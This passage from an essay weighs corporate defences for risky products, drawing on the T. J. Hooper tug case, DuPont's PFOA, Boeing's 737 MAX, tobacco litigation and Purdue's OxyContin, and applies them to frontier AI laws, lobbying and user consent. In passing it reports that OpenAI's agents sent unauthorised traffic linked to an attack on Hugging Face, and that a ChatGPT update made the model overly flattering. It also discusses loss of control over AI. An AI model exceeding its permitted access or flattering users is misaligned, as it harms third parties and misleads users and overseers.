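If nobody could control the most powerful AI, it would hardly matter which country had built it. Supporters of racing often reply that researchers will solve the control problem, and that they need more capable models to study. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that newer models help. But if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation before the next one replaces it. Even if researchers solved the problem, other dangers would remain. The losing country might start a war to stop the winner, or whoever controlled the AI might misuse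 it.

The best answer from those who favor racing is that a country with a year's lead can spend six months on testing and still be ahead. This is a good argument for having a lead, but the time only helps if the leading country is willing to use it, and a government that thinks every delay helps China will not be.

So even where the security claim is right, it supports protecting America's lead more clearly than it supports building AI faster. America can protect its lead by guarding its laboratories and restricting chip exports. If China can steal a model, building it sooner mostly means China gets it sooner. The US government has not always acted as if it believed its own argument. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 AI chips to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the proceeds. By November 2026 his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was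 saying America would restrict sales of advanced chips to China.

### What the two governments have done

Trump still opposes slowing AI development. On 26 September 2026 he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to the Associated Press. Three days later, while signing a voluntary accord with six technology companies, he vowed never to "stifle" AI. At a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen on 19 November, he rejected "any form of globalist regulation", though he said AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

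Trump has nevertheless been negotiating with China about the dangers. He and Xi Jinping agreed in May to start talks on AI, as TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reported. In September they agreed to set up a channel to warn each other about AI incidents. Bessent has said the talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to terrorists. In November he said he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

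None of these agreements limits how fast either country develops AI, and their announcements mention no inspections. McGuire thinks the September results may be close to the most that the two countries' relations allow. For the warning channel to work, each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents. But the talks are evidence against the premise that China would refuse any restraint. Xi has called for AI to remain under human control, and each government now has a way to find out whether the other is serious about that. The two leaders expect to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

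### Who decides what the nation needs

Deciding what national security requires is a government's job. The government has intelligence about China that an AI company lacks, it can negotiate with Beijing, and voters can remove it. A company can give its opinion, but it profits if the country decides it needs the company's systems, and it cannot sign a treaty. If a company says it builds dangerous systems for the country's sake, it should be willing to slow down or stop when the government asks, and to support inspections that would make an agreement with China possible. If it appeals to the national interest only when it wants fewer rules, it is not acting as if it believes the argument.

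Governments can misjudge a threat, and lobbying by companies can lead them to do so. Trump has the authority to reject a slowdown, but that does not make the four premises true. He also has not ordered any company to train its next model as fast as it can, so each company remains responsible for its own pace.

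## "We obeyed the law"

Firms that make this argument claim that the public should decide, through its laws, which risks are acceptable, so a firm that met every rule that applied to it did nothing wrong. This reasoning would also excuse a firm for selling products with any hazards that legislators had not yet noticed, which in a new industry may be most of them.

The argument is partly right. Nobody elected a chemical company's directors to decide how much cancer a town should tolerate, and they profit from allowing more. A regulator can hear from neighbours and workers as well as the company, and can hold competitors to the same standard. A firm can also be too cautious on other people's behalf. If a drug company withdraws an approved medicine because of a rare side effect, patients who would have accepted the risk lose the choice. It also seems unfair to tell a firm what to do and then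 punish it for complying.

### What compliance proves in court

In March 1928 the tugs *Montrose* and *T. J. Hooper* were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale came up off New Jersey and two of the barges sank. The masters' own radio receivers did not work, so they missed a forecast of stronger winds. Four other tows had already taken shelter. Only one shipping line supplied its tugs with receivers, so the tugs' owner could say it had done what most of the trade did.

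Judge Learned Hand held the tugs liable anyway. He wrote in Go Syfert's *The Tj Hooper, 60 F.2d 737 (2d Cir. 1932)* that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must finally decide what care requires. He didn't strictly need that principle, because he also found that the trade had no settled custom about receivers. A federal statute on ships' radios didn't change the result. It covered transmitters, which crews used to call for help, and Hand thought it had no bearing on whether a tug should be able to hear the weather.

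American courts treat safety regulations much as they treat custom. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of the case law, compliance with a safety rule is evidence that a product is safe, but not conclusive evidence. Geistfeld (2014) explains in *Tort Law in the Age of Statutes* that this need not be disrespectful to regulators, because courts ask whether a precaution costs less than the harm it would prevent, and a regulator may have considered only part of that harm.

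Suppose a guard for an electric heater costs $8 and would prevent $5 worth of burns and $6 worth of house fires. A regulator concerned only with burns would be right not to require the guard. But a court that has to consider fires as well should find the heater defective without it, because the guard costs less than the $11 of harm it would prevent. If the regulator had weighed both dangers and rejected the guard as too expensive, Geistfeld thinks the court should accept that judgement, and compliance would then be a complete defence.

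Critics want courts to accept regulatory compliance as a defence more often. A 1991 study for the American Law Institute argued that regulators have more expertise than juries and can consider a whole market rather than one injury. Opponents reply that regulators make mistakes too. Some states have sided with manufacturers. According to Law Journal Newsletters (2017), compliance in Texas and Michigan creates a legal presumption in the manufacturer's favour, but a violation creates none against it.

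### Where federal law protects the firm

Congress can decide whether obeying federal rules shields a firm from liability under state law. Under the Consumer Product Safety Act, it does not (Justia, *Sec. 2074*, 2010). For some other products, federal law does shield firms from certain claims. In 2011 the Supreme Court held that it bars claims that a vaccine's design was defective and that makers of generic drugs should have changed their warning labels. That same year, the Court allowed a suit over a car's seat belt, although the federal rule had let manufacturers choose that type.

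The Supreme Court extended this protection in June 2026, in *Monsanto v. Durnell*. John Durnell had sued Monsanto for selling the weedkiller Roundup without a cancer warning, and a Missouri jury had found in his favour in 2023. The justices ruled seven to two that federal pesticide law bars such claims when the EPA has approved the label without a cancer warning (Hjelmaas, *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*). The law firm Dechert says the reasoning also applies to over-the-counter drugs, cosmetics and some foods.

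The ruling assumes that the agency has done its job. Before the EPA registers a pesticide, the manufacturer must give it information about the formula, possible harmful effects and testing, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Monsanto v. Durnell* (2026). *Supreme Court Reinforces EPA's Primary Role in Pesticide Labeling* (2026) explains that the protection applies when a firm omits a warning that the agency, having assessed the data itself, found unnecessary. That is a sensible way to decide whether a Missouri jury may overrule a federal agency, but a firm that kept an alarming study from the agency would still have wronged its customers, whether or not they could sue.

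### DuPont and a chemical without a limit

Starting in 1951, DuPont used PFOA, a chemical that hardly breaks down in nature, to make Teflon at a plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let companies keep using some 62,000 existing chemicals without first showing that they were safe. The EPA set no enforceable limit on PFOA in drinking water until 2024, so for decades DuPont could truthfully say that it had no such limit to break.

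DuPont knew far more about PFOA than the EPA did. In 1981, after its supplier 3M reported eye defects in the offspring of exposed rats, DuPont looked at the babies of seven women who had worked with PFOA and found eye or facial defects in two. Seven births are too few to prove much, but the company took the risk seriously enough to move women out of that work. In 1984 it found PFOA in tap water near the plant. In 1991 its own scientists set a guideline of one part per billion for drinking water, and one local supply contained about three times as much. The EPA learned most of this in 2001 from Robert Bilott, a lawyer who had obtained the company's papers in a lawsuit while representing a farmer whose cattle were dying.

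So the public could not have decided that this risk was acceptable, because the company held the evidence. DuPont's claim to have obeyed the law was also doubtful, since the 1976 Act required firms to report signs of substantial risk. In 2005 the company paid $16.5 million to settle the EPA's charges that it had failed to do so, without admitting liability. Epidemiologists who studied some 69,000 people in the area later found probable links between PFOA and six conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer.

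Roy Shapira and Luigi Zingales examined the trial documents in 2017 and concluded that polluting had been a rational choice for DuPont, given its chances of getting away with it. If they are right, the lack of a legal limit explains why continuing to pollute made sense for the company, but does not show that it was entitled to do so.

### Boeing and an approval built on its own information

The Federal Aviation Administration certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time. False readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, said afterwards that the company had followed its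 usual steps for design and certification.

The FAA relied on Boeing for much of its information and delegated many of the checks to Boeing's own employees. In 2016 Boeing let MCAS move the tail about four times as far as first planned and made it work at low speeds. The FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to learn did not know about the low-speed change, and they agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived those officials. Prosecutors charged only one of the two, and a jury acquitted him. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator training, which gave it a reason to keep training short.

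After the first crash, the FAA had better information and still made a bad decision. Its analysts estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software, yet the agency let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. Boeing could fairly cite that decision in its defence, but the FAA had only permitted airlines to fly the plane, and Boeing could still have advised them to ground it.

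### Writing the rule and then obeying it

Cigarette companies did as much as any industry to shape the rules they later cited. In 1965 Congress required a mild warning on cigarette packets and, with the industry's support, stopped the Federal Trade Commission from requiring a stronger one in advertisements. Companies later cited a 1969 version of the law as a defense in court, and in 1992 the Supreme Court held that this version blocked some claims that they should have warned smokers better.

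Senior staff of Brown & Williamson, Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds and Liggett have also testified in lawsuits about who is responsible for tobacco policy. They were defensive about newer issues but more willing to accept that their companies should do something about smoking by young people, an older issue. Other industries have followed a similar pattern in taking on social responsibilities, but a clothing firm can stop using child labour and go on selling clothes. A cigarette company's main problem is the cigarette itself. The law already barred teenagers from buying cigarettes, and helping to keep cigarettes from them did not affect the rest of the business.

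These cases suggest four conditions for giving compliance moral weight:

1. The rule addresses the hazard in question.
2. The regulator had the information that the firm had.
3. The firm did not weaken the rule.
4. Nothing learned since undermines it.

The tug owner failed the first condition, and DuPont failed the first two. Boeing failed the second and, after October 2018, the fourth. The third condition needs care, because firms often know things legislators don't, and their advice can improve a rule. A firm is at fault when it lobbies against a limit and then cites the absence of that limit as the public's decision.

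A firm that meets all four conditions has a good defence even if people are hurt. The makers of the oral polio vaccine came close to meeting them while polio was still common, since health officials knew the vaccine caused rare cases of paralysis and recommended it anyway. A firm that fails any of the conditions has to justify the risk in some other way.

### What the AI laws require

The main laws on frontier AI mostly require developers to have a safety plan and tell people about it. The table covers the largest developers' duties.

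| Measure | What it requires | What it leaves to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties on general-purpose models | Test the most capable models, assess and reduce their large-scale risks, secure them and report serious incidents | Much of the judgement about how much remaining risk is acceptable |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | The danger thresholds and the safeguards |
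| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a similar framework; report incidents within 72 hours | The danger thresholds and the safeguards |
| California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025 | Nothing compulsory; a developer could seek certification from a private body that the state had approved | Whether to take part |

The European law is the strongest of these. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers, test their models, fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover and make them restrict or withdraw a model. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) says that at most AI laboratories outsiders can ask, warn or publish but "cannot stop anything". That understates the Commission's legal powers, though the Commission has yet to show how it will use them.

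SB 53 makes the promises a company writes for itself enforceable, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation. But the company may change those promises if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards required by the framework OpenAI had written. OpenAI said it had complied and that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

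SB 813 would have gone further in the developer's favour. As introduced, it let a certified developer use the certificate as a defence in lawsuits over injuries caused by its model. Whether that would be fair depends on the certifier. A certifier that could see the developer's test results and refuse a certificate might know more than most regulators, but developers would have a reason to seek a lenient one. Illinois legislators have also taken up frontier AI, in SB 315, and there too a duty to let outsiders check a safety plan would matter more than a duty to publish one.

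### Can a developer rely on them?

The laws address catastrophic risks but leave gaps. The EU Act largely exempts research and testing on models not yet on the market, although developers use their newest models in-house before releasing them. Under SB 53, a loss of control over a model is a reportable incident if it causes death or bodily injury, so a break-in at another company's servers may not qualify on that ground.

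Reporting duties also depend on a developer understanding what it has seen. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic from the company's agents in May 2026 but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July, after the attack on Hugging Face. Unlike DuPont, which stayed silent, OpenAI published what it found. But a regulator that relied on OpenAI's reports would also have missed the traffic's wider significance until the audit.

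The fourth condition is the hardest for developers to meet. Legislators passed the EU Act in 2024 and SB 53 in 2025. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that the industry must slow the pace at which it improves its most advanced models, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. Because both have called for a slowdown, neither can treat those earlier laws as proof that the public has accepted the present pace.

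### Lobbying in both directions

OpenAI has argued both for and against regulation. In 2022 it told European officials that they should not class general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk in themselves. In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate for a licensing agency. In 2025 the company asked the federal government to shield developers from state AI laws, and suggested that California treat firms that had signed the European code of practice as complying with the state's rules. In 2026 it supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would have protected developers from liability for disasters, including the deaths of 100 or more people, if they had published safety reports and had not caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. Under that bill, "we obeyed the law" would have been a complete defense against victims' claims, and the developer would have written much of the standard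 it had to obey.

Anthropic opposed SB 3444. It endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, though the bill required fairly little of Anthropic, which already published a safety framework. It also publicly opposed a proposed ten-year federal ban on state AI laws, and in 2026 gave $20 million to a political group that supports AI safeguards. But in 2024 it asked California to remove from SB 1047 the state's power to act against a developer before any harm had occurred. Legislators made many of the changes it wanted, and it then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

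Meta refused to sign the European code in 2025, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the EU's AI Act, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have helped to fund a political group that campaigned against Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. The version that the state legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. After industry lobbying, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a text closer to California's, without the ban. Developers that lobbied against the ban can't cite its absence as evidence that New Yorkers accept the risk.

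## "Customers chose the risk"

A firm that makes this argument says it did its customers no wrong, because they knew the product was dangerous and bought it anyway. The argument relies on an old principle, by which a surgeon who cuts open a willing patient has not assaulted him. If the argument were sound, a firm could sell any hazard to any willing adult, however many people it killed. The firm would not even have to show that the benefits exceeded the harm, because each customer would already have weighed them.

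Consent has this effect only when it is valid. For a hazardous product, the person taking the risk should:

- know what the risk is;
- be competent to judge it;
- have a real alternative;
- be able to stop;
- be the one who bears the harm.

Customers don't need expert knowledge of toxicology to buy bleach, but the worse the possible harm from a product, the more evidence its seller should be able to show that customers understood the risk and chose to accept it.

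### Assumption of risk

American courts call the legal version of this argument "assumption of risk." Under *Restatement (Second) of Torts § 496A* (1965), a person who voluntarily accepts a risk he actually understands cannot recover damages, even from a reckless defendant. In one illustration, a man recklessly sets off fireworks in a public place, and a stray rocket injures two people. The one who knew the danger and came closer to enjoy the show cannot recover, but the one who should have noticed the danger and didn't still can.

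The most famous case arose from the Flopper, a moving belt at Coney Island on which customers tried to stay upright. A man watched others tumble, then stepped on, fell and broke his kneecap. Judge Benjamin Cardozo ruled against him in 1929, writing that "the timorous may stay at home" (Simons, 2002, *Reflections on Assumption of Risk*).

Earlier courts had found consent in much less voluntary choices. In 1900 a Massachusetts court ruled against a worker who had complained about a rack of hatchets before a hatchet fell on him. His employer had told him to use the racks or leave, and the court treated his staying as acceptance of the risk. But a worker who stays because he needs his wages has hardly agreed to be injured. States later replaced this doctrine for most workplace injuries with schemes that make employers pay compensation regardless of fault.

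For other accidents, most courts now divide the blame. If a skater sees that a rink's ice is dangerously slick and unwisely carries on, a jury might find him 30% at fault and reduce his damages by that share. Simons would keep the complete defence for two situations. In one, the victim preferred the dangerous conduct to the safe alternative, like a passenger who urges a driver to speed. In the other, he asked for help from someone who was free to refuse, like a stranded motorist who begs a lift from a drunk driver. Few smokers fit either description. Most would have preferred nicotine without the cancer, and the companies advertised for customers rather than reluctantly agreeing to supply them.

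### Fourteen executives on "choice"

Cigarette companies began regularly invoking personal responsibility in 1977, according to *The Origins of Personal Responsibility Rhetoric in News Coverage* (Mejia, Dorfman and colleagues, 2014). They preferred the phrase "freedom of choice". *Tobacco industry use of personal responsibility rhetoric in public relations and litigation* (Friedman, Cheyne and colleagues, 2015) found that the companies used this phrase in public relations to mean liberty and in court to mean that smokers alone were to blame.

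*How the health belief model helps the tobacco industry* (Balbach, Smith and Malone, 2006) examines what tobacco executives said under oath about choice. The researchers collected 95 transcripts of testimony by 14 senior people from six cigarette companies and the Tobacco Institute. They drew up themes from 24 of the transcripts, then coded all 95. The executives described smoking as an adult's decision and said their own duty was to provide information.

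They were much vaguer about whether the information had to be true. James Morgan of Philip Morris said customers should consider the company's statements alongside everything else they had heard. When a lawyer asked whether the company wanted people to rely on what it told them, Morgan would not accept the word "rely". His colleague Geoffrey Bible rejected the Surgeon General's definition of addiction, but conceded that "your choice is limited if you are addicted to something".

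The researchers chose the themes, and lawyers had presumably prepared the witnesses. So the study is better evidence of how the companies wanted to divide responsibility than of what executives privately thought.

### Counting words in 159 trials

*Big tobacco focuses on the facts to hide the truth* (Risi and Proctor, 2019) used a more mechanical method. In 2006 Florida's Supreme Court broke up a class action by the state's smokers, who then had to sue one at a time. Risi and Proctor collected both sides' closing arguments from 159 of those trials, held between 2008 and 2016, with more than 10 million words for each side. For each phrase, they calculated the share of its uses that came from the smokers' lawyers. To keep one lawyer's favourite phrase from distorting the results, they also calculated the probability that a random closing argument for a smoker would use the phrase more often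 than a random one for the defence.

| Phrase | Uses by cigarette companies' lawyers | Uses by smokers' lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| "had the ability to quit" | 241 | 2 |
| "he never" or "she never" | 1,915 | 236 |
| "decision" or "decisions" | 2,857 | 761 |
| "free choice" | 32 | 450 |
| "their customers" | 3 | 199 |
| "profits" | 1 | 204 |

The smokers' lawyers used the phrase "free choice" 14 times as often as the companies' lawyers did. They liked to quote a 1980 document in which the Tobacco Institute admitted that the industry couldn't defend smoking as a free choice if the smoker was addicted. The companies' lawyers argued that smoking was a choice without using the phrase, by describing what one smoker had decided, enjoyed and failed to do. They also mentioned relatives about twice as often as the smokers' lawyers did. In mock trials in the 1980s, industry lawyers had discovered that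 a smoker's family could be the best witnesses for the defence, because they remembered warning him.

A wife's warnings show that her husband had heard about the danger, but they are much weaker evidence that he could stop. A man who keeps smoking while his children beg him to quit may be finding it very hard.

Florida's smokers had to prove that addiction caused their illness, so words about quitting are probably more common in these trials than in others. Proctor has also testified for smokers, though anyone can repeat the counts. Any defence lawyer will focus on what the plaintiff did, so the pattern alone does not show that the defence was wrong.

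### Did everyone know?

Andrew Tisch, who ran Lorillard, testified that he was not convinced that smoking causes disease. Asked how smokers could know what he did not, he replied that there was "a tremendous amount of information out there". A smoker who believed Tisch would have had no reason to quit. *Tobacco industry issues management organizations* reports that a lawyer at British American Tobacco called the American companies' position a "tightrope policy" because they could not say that smoking was either bad or good for people.

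The Texas Supreme Court heard both claims in one case, *American Tobacco Co. v. Grinnell* (1997). Wiley Grinnell started smoking in 1952, at 19, and developed lung cancer 33 years later. American Tobacco said it had owed him no warning because the dangers were already common knowledge in 1952. But when the judges asked its lawyer in 1996 whether smoking was dangerous, he would admit only that it was a statistical "risk factor" and said, "We do not agree that smoking causes lung cancer because we don't know."

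The judges still accepted that people in 1952 knew smoking was generally harmful. They cited rulings going back to 1898 and decades of books and magazine articles. One of the Grinnell family's experts also agreed that most adults would have known this. But the company had not shown that people knew cigarettes were addictive, so part of the family's case could go ahead.

Other evidence also suggests that smokers knew a good deal. Viscusi, who has been an expert witness for the tobacco industry, analysed a 1985 survey in which Americans guessed that about 43 of every 100 smokers would get lung cancer. The true figure was probably between 5 and 10, so people overestimated that risk, at least.

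But a smoker can know that cigarettes kill and still misjudge the risk to herself. *Written Direct*, the psychologist Neil Weinstein's testimony for the US government against the cigarette companies, lists four kinds of information that people need to understand a hazard, including how hard the harm is to avoid. A 15-year-old girl who plans to smoke for a year and then quit may know the exact death rate but be badly wrong about her own chances, because quitting may be harder than she expects.

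The government won that case in 2006. *Prevalence and Characteristics of Twitter Posts About Court-Ordered, Tobacco-Related Corrective Statements* reports that the companies eventually had to publish corrections in newspapers and on television about subjects including addiction and the supposed benefits of "light" cigarettes. A company cannot credibly claim that customers accepted a risk if it misled them about that risk.

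### Children, addiction and other people's smoke

Nearly nine in ten Americans who smoke daily first tried a cigarette by age 18. In History News Network's *Should Historians Be Working for the Tobacco Industry?*, Proctor asks whether children of 12 or 13 knew that cigarettes could give them emphysema. *Epidemiological evidence in law* raises the same doubt about a South Korean ruling that the risks were widely known. The industry can answer that these children went on buying cigarettes as adults, but that is a good answer only if they could stop.

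One executive in Balbach's study pointed out that 40 million people had quit, and the United States now has more former smokers than current ones. Addiction makes quitting harder but not impossible. But in 2022 about two-thirds of American smokers wanted to quit, roughly half tried, and fewer than one in ten succeeded. An adult's choice to keep smoking is therefore much less free than the choice he made to start as a teenager, when he was too young to decide for his adult self.

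The argument fails completely for people who breathe other people's smoke. In 1991 non-smoking flight attendants sued the cigarette companies over diseases they blamed on years in smoky cabins. FAMRI's *Brion Trial* records that the companies settled in 1997, four months into the trial. The attendants had not bought the cigarettes, and they could avoid the smoke only by leaving their jobs.

### Climbers and motorcyclists

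Mountaineering comes much closer to meeting the conditions. Between 1921 and 2006, about 1.3% of the people who went above base camp on Everest died. Climbers know that people die there, usually train for years, and can turn back on most days. Motorcyclists are nearly 28 times as likely as people in cars to die for each mile they travel, but they can see that they lack a car's steel shell, and they can sell the motorcycle whenever they like. Neither case meets the conditions perfectly. Rescuers and hired porters also die on mountains, and a porter may have few other ways to earn a living.

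Even when customers choose a risky activity, they consent only to the risks they know about. A climber who accepts that he may fall has not accepted the risk of a rope that frays if its maker knew about the defect and didn't tell him.

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued for letting people knowingly take risks with their own lives. If a man is about to cross an unsafe bridge, Mill wrote, we may stop him to make sure he knows the danger. If he knows and still wants to cross, we should let him, unless he is a child or not in his right mind. Only a climber can say what a summit is worth to him, and an official who forbids the climb puts his own preferences in place of the climber's. The same goes for a pensioner who has enjoyed cigarettes for fifty years and does not want to give them up. *Tobacco in Australia* lists "nanny state" and "adult choice" among the industry's stock phrases,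 but companies use them because people do value making their own decisions.

The claim that smokers chose the risk is a good argument against banning cigarettes for adults. It is a much weaker defence of the companies, because Mill's traveller has to be told that the bridge is unsafe, and the companies spent decades disputing that cigarettes were harmful.

### What a chatbot user agrees to

AI systems create some risks for the people who use them and others for everyone. Users may get bad advice, lose their privacy or become dependent on a chatbot. Their consent can partly justify exposing them to these risks. ChatGPT displays a notice that it can make mistakes, and a lawyer who ignores it and files a brief full of invented cases has mainly himself to blame. But users can't learn from the notice how often ChatGPT is wrong, or on which subjects.

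Clicking "I agree" to terms of use is even weaker evidence that a customer understood the risk. Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join a fictitious social network whose terms required them to hand over their first-born child, and 98% missed the clause. A contract can still protect the company from liability when the customer did not understand the risk. Simons notes that a health club's waiver may be valid even if the member did not know about the particular hazard that injured her, though courts are less willing to enforce waivers for essential services or reckless conduct.

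Emotional dependence is harder to warn about, because it grows gradually and the user may welcome it. In 2025 researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. The researchers did not control how much people used it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. That October, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users showed signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people.

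A chatbot can also change after someone has decided to use it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too flattering. Users had not chosen that risk, and many would not have noticed it. The company could measure the change across millions of conversations, but each user saw only their own.

For minors, consent has to come partly from parents. OpenAI's terms require users to be at least 13 and to have a parent's permission if they are under 18, but a child can falsely claim to meet these requirements by ticking a box. In a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, 72% of American teenagers said they had tried an AI companion. Character.AI, which faced lawsuits over users' deaths, barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025. Checking ages and limiting the product protect minors far better than terms of service do.

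### Nobody can consent for everyone

In late 2025, 800 million people, about a tenth of humanity, used ChatGPT each week. If an AI system helped someone start a pandemic, or if people lost control of one, everyone else would be in the same danger without having agreed to anything. Users cannot accept that risk on other people's behalf, just as airline passengers who smoked could not accept the risk of cancer for flight attendants.

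The subscriber has not clearly accepted the risk for herself either. A smoker who quits greatly reduces her own risk of cancer, but someone who cancels a chatbot subscription loses a useful tool and still faces almost exactly the same chance of catastrophe. A subscriber may therefore keep paying even if she thinks developers should stop, so we cannot infer from her payments which risks she accepts.

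Developers might reply that nobody gets everyone's consent for anything. Airliners fly over people who have never bought a ticket, and there would be no airlines if each of those people had a veto. The developers would be right, so unanimous consent is too much to ask.

### Could voters consent instead?

An elected government can approve a nuclear power station even if some people living nearby object, and it could approve frontier AI in the same way. That approval would not mean much unless voters knew roughly what they were accepting and their government had the power to refuse.

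Polls suggest that Americans would not approve of the present course. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. Gallup's partner, the Special Competitive Studies Project, wants the United States to lead in AI, so it had no obvious reason to seek that answer. That autumn, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against a race to superhuman AI, asked 2,000 American adults a more pointed question. It found that 64% thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it was proven safe and controllable, and 5% favoured fast, unregulated development.

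These answers are weak evidence of what people would choose after a long public debate. Many respondents had probably thought little about superhuman AI, and answering a poll did not require them to give anything up. Elected leaders are also entitled to overrule public opinion. Trump opposes a slowdown, and his election gives that decision some authority for Americans, though presumably few of them voted mainly on AI.

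The claim that customers chose the risk does not justify exposing the rest of the world to it. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, a median of 34% of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, and 16% were more excited than concerned. A Kenyan farmer who cannot vote in American elections and may never have used a chatbot would be exposed to the same catastrophe. Her government could represent her only through an international agreement that it was free to refuse.

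## "The misusers are to blame"

Many products cause harm when someone misuses them, and the firm can then blame that person, such as a drunk driver who kills a pedestrian or a landlord who lets old paint flake within a toddler's reach. Consent can't justify these harms, because the victims did not accept the danger. This argument depends instead on two premises: the product is safe when used properly, and only the misuser is responsible for harm from misuse. The same reasoning would justify selling almost any poison to almost anyone, as long as the label warned against using it on people.

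### When another person's act breaks the chain

In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré imagined a man who throws a lighted cigarette into bracken. The flames are dying when a stranger deliberately pours petrol on them, and the forest burns down. Hart and Honoré held that the stranger, not the smoker, caused the forest fire, because a free, deliberate and informed act by another person normally breaks the chain of responsibility. Without such a principle, a shopkeeper who sold a hammer would share the blame for any murder the customer committed with it, and shopkeepers would have to monitor what their customers did.

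But sometimes the other person's act is what one should have guarded against. In *Hines v. Garrett* (1921), a train carried a young woman about a mile past her stop in Virginia, and the crew let her off to walk back past Hoboes' Hollow. Two men raped her on the way. The court held that their crimes did not excuse the railroad, because the danger of an attack was what made it careless to leave her there. The *Restatement of Torts* states the same rule for negligence in general. So a maker can't use a customer's wrongdoing as a defense if it was negligent to ignore that risk.

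### "Hammer on the abusers"

Purdue Pharma launched OxyContin, a slow-release opioid painkiller, in 1996. People soon found that crushing a tablet released the whole dose at once. On 26 January 2001 a sales representative told Richard Sackler, who ran the company, about a meeting organised by mothers whose children had died of overdoses. Six days later Sackler argued in a private email that the company should "hammer on the abusers in every way possible", and called them "reckless criminals". The Massachusetts Attorney General quoted the email in a lawsuit against Purdue. Sackler wrote in another email that year that "Abusers aren't victims; they are the victimizers", according to Connecticut's lawsuit (Claims Journal, 2019).

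The Massachusetts complaint places the first email after a prosecutor's report of 59 deaths in one state, suggesting that Sackler was reacting to it. Its footnotes show that he wrote the email a week before he commented on that report. The correction makes little difference because he had already heard about the mothers, but the complaint presents one side's allegations and should be read with care.

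Sackler had a point about some of the people he blamed. Those who robbed pharmacies or sold pills to teenagers were committing crimes, and many patients in severe pain needed the drug. But Purdue had plenty of warning. In 1997, when it was considering selling OxyContin in some countries without the usual controls on narcotics, the drug's inventor, Robert Kaiko, told Sackler that drugs containing oxycodone were "still among the most abused opioids in the U.S." Sackler asked in reply how much the change would improve sales. Telling doctors that a drug is hard to abuse also makes abuse more likely, and in 2007 an affiliated company, Purdue Frederick, pleaded guilty to a felony and admitted that employees had marketed OxyContin as less addictive and less open to abuse than other painkillers.

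Purdue also stretched the idea of abuse to cover its own patients. In a 2008 pamphlet it told doctors that addiction "is not caused by drugs" and that exposure triggers it in susceptible people, "most commonly through abuse". By that account, a patient who became addicted while following the prescription would look like a misuser. According to the Attorney General, 671 people who had filled prescriptions for Purdue's opioids in Massachusetts since 2009 later died of opioid overdoses, though the figure doesn't show which drug killed them. The Attorney General also alleged that Purdue kept promoting its drugs to doctors it knew were writing dangerous prescriptions. If so, Purdue did not act as if it believed its own argument, since a firm that blamed abusers would stop marketing to the doctors who supplied them.

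In 2010 Purdue made OxyContin tablets harder to crush. Abuse of the drug fell, but many users switched to heroin. The economists Abby Alpert, David Powell and Rosalie Pacula concluded in 2018 that the new tablet explained a large share of the later rise in heroin deaths. A tougher tablet might have done more good in 1996, before so many people depended on the drug.

### Slums, parents and lead paint

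By 1904 a doctor in Queensland, Australia, had traced lead poisoning in children to house paint. American companies kept selling interior lead paint for decades, and National Lead, which made the Dutch Boy brand, gave children colouring books that promoted it. In 1956 Manfred Bowditch, the health and safety director of the Lead Industries Association, wrote in a letter that the basic solution to childhood lead poisoning was to get rid of the slums. He wrote that the next step was to educate parents, but that most of the cases were in Black and Puerto Rican families, and he asked how anyone could tackle that job. The historians Markowitz and Rosner later published the letter.

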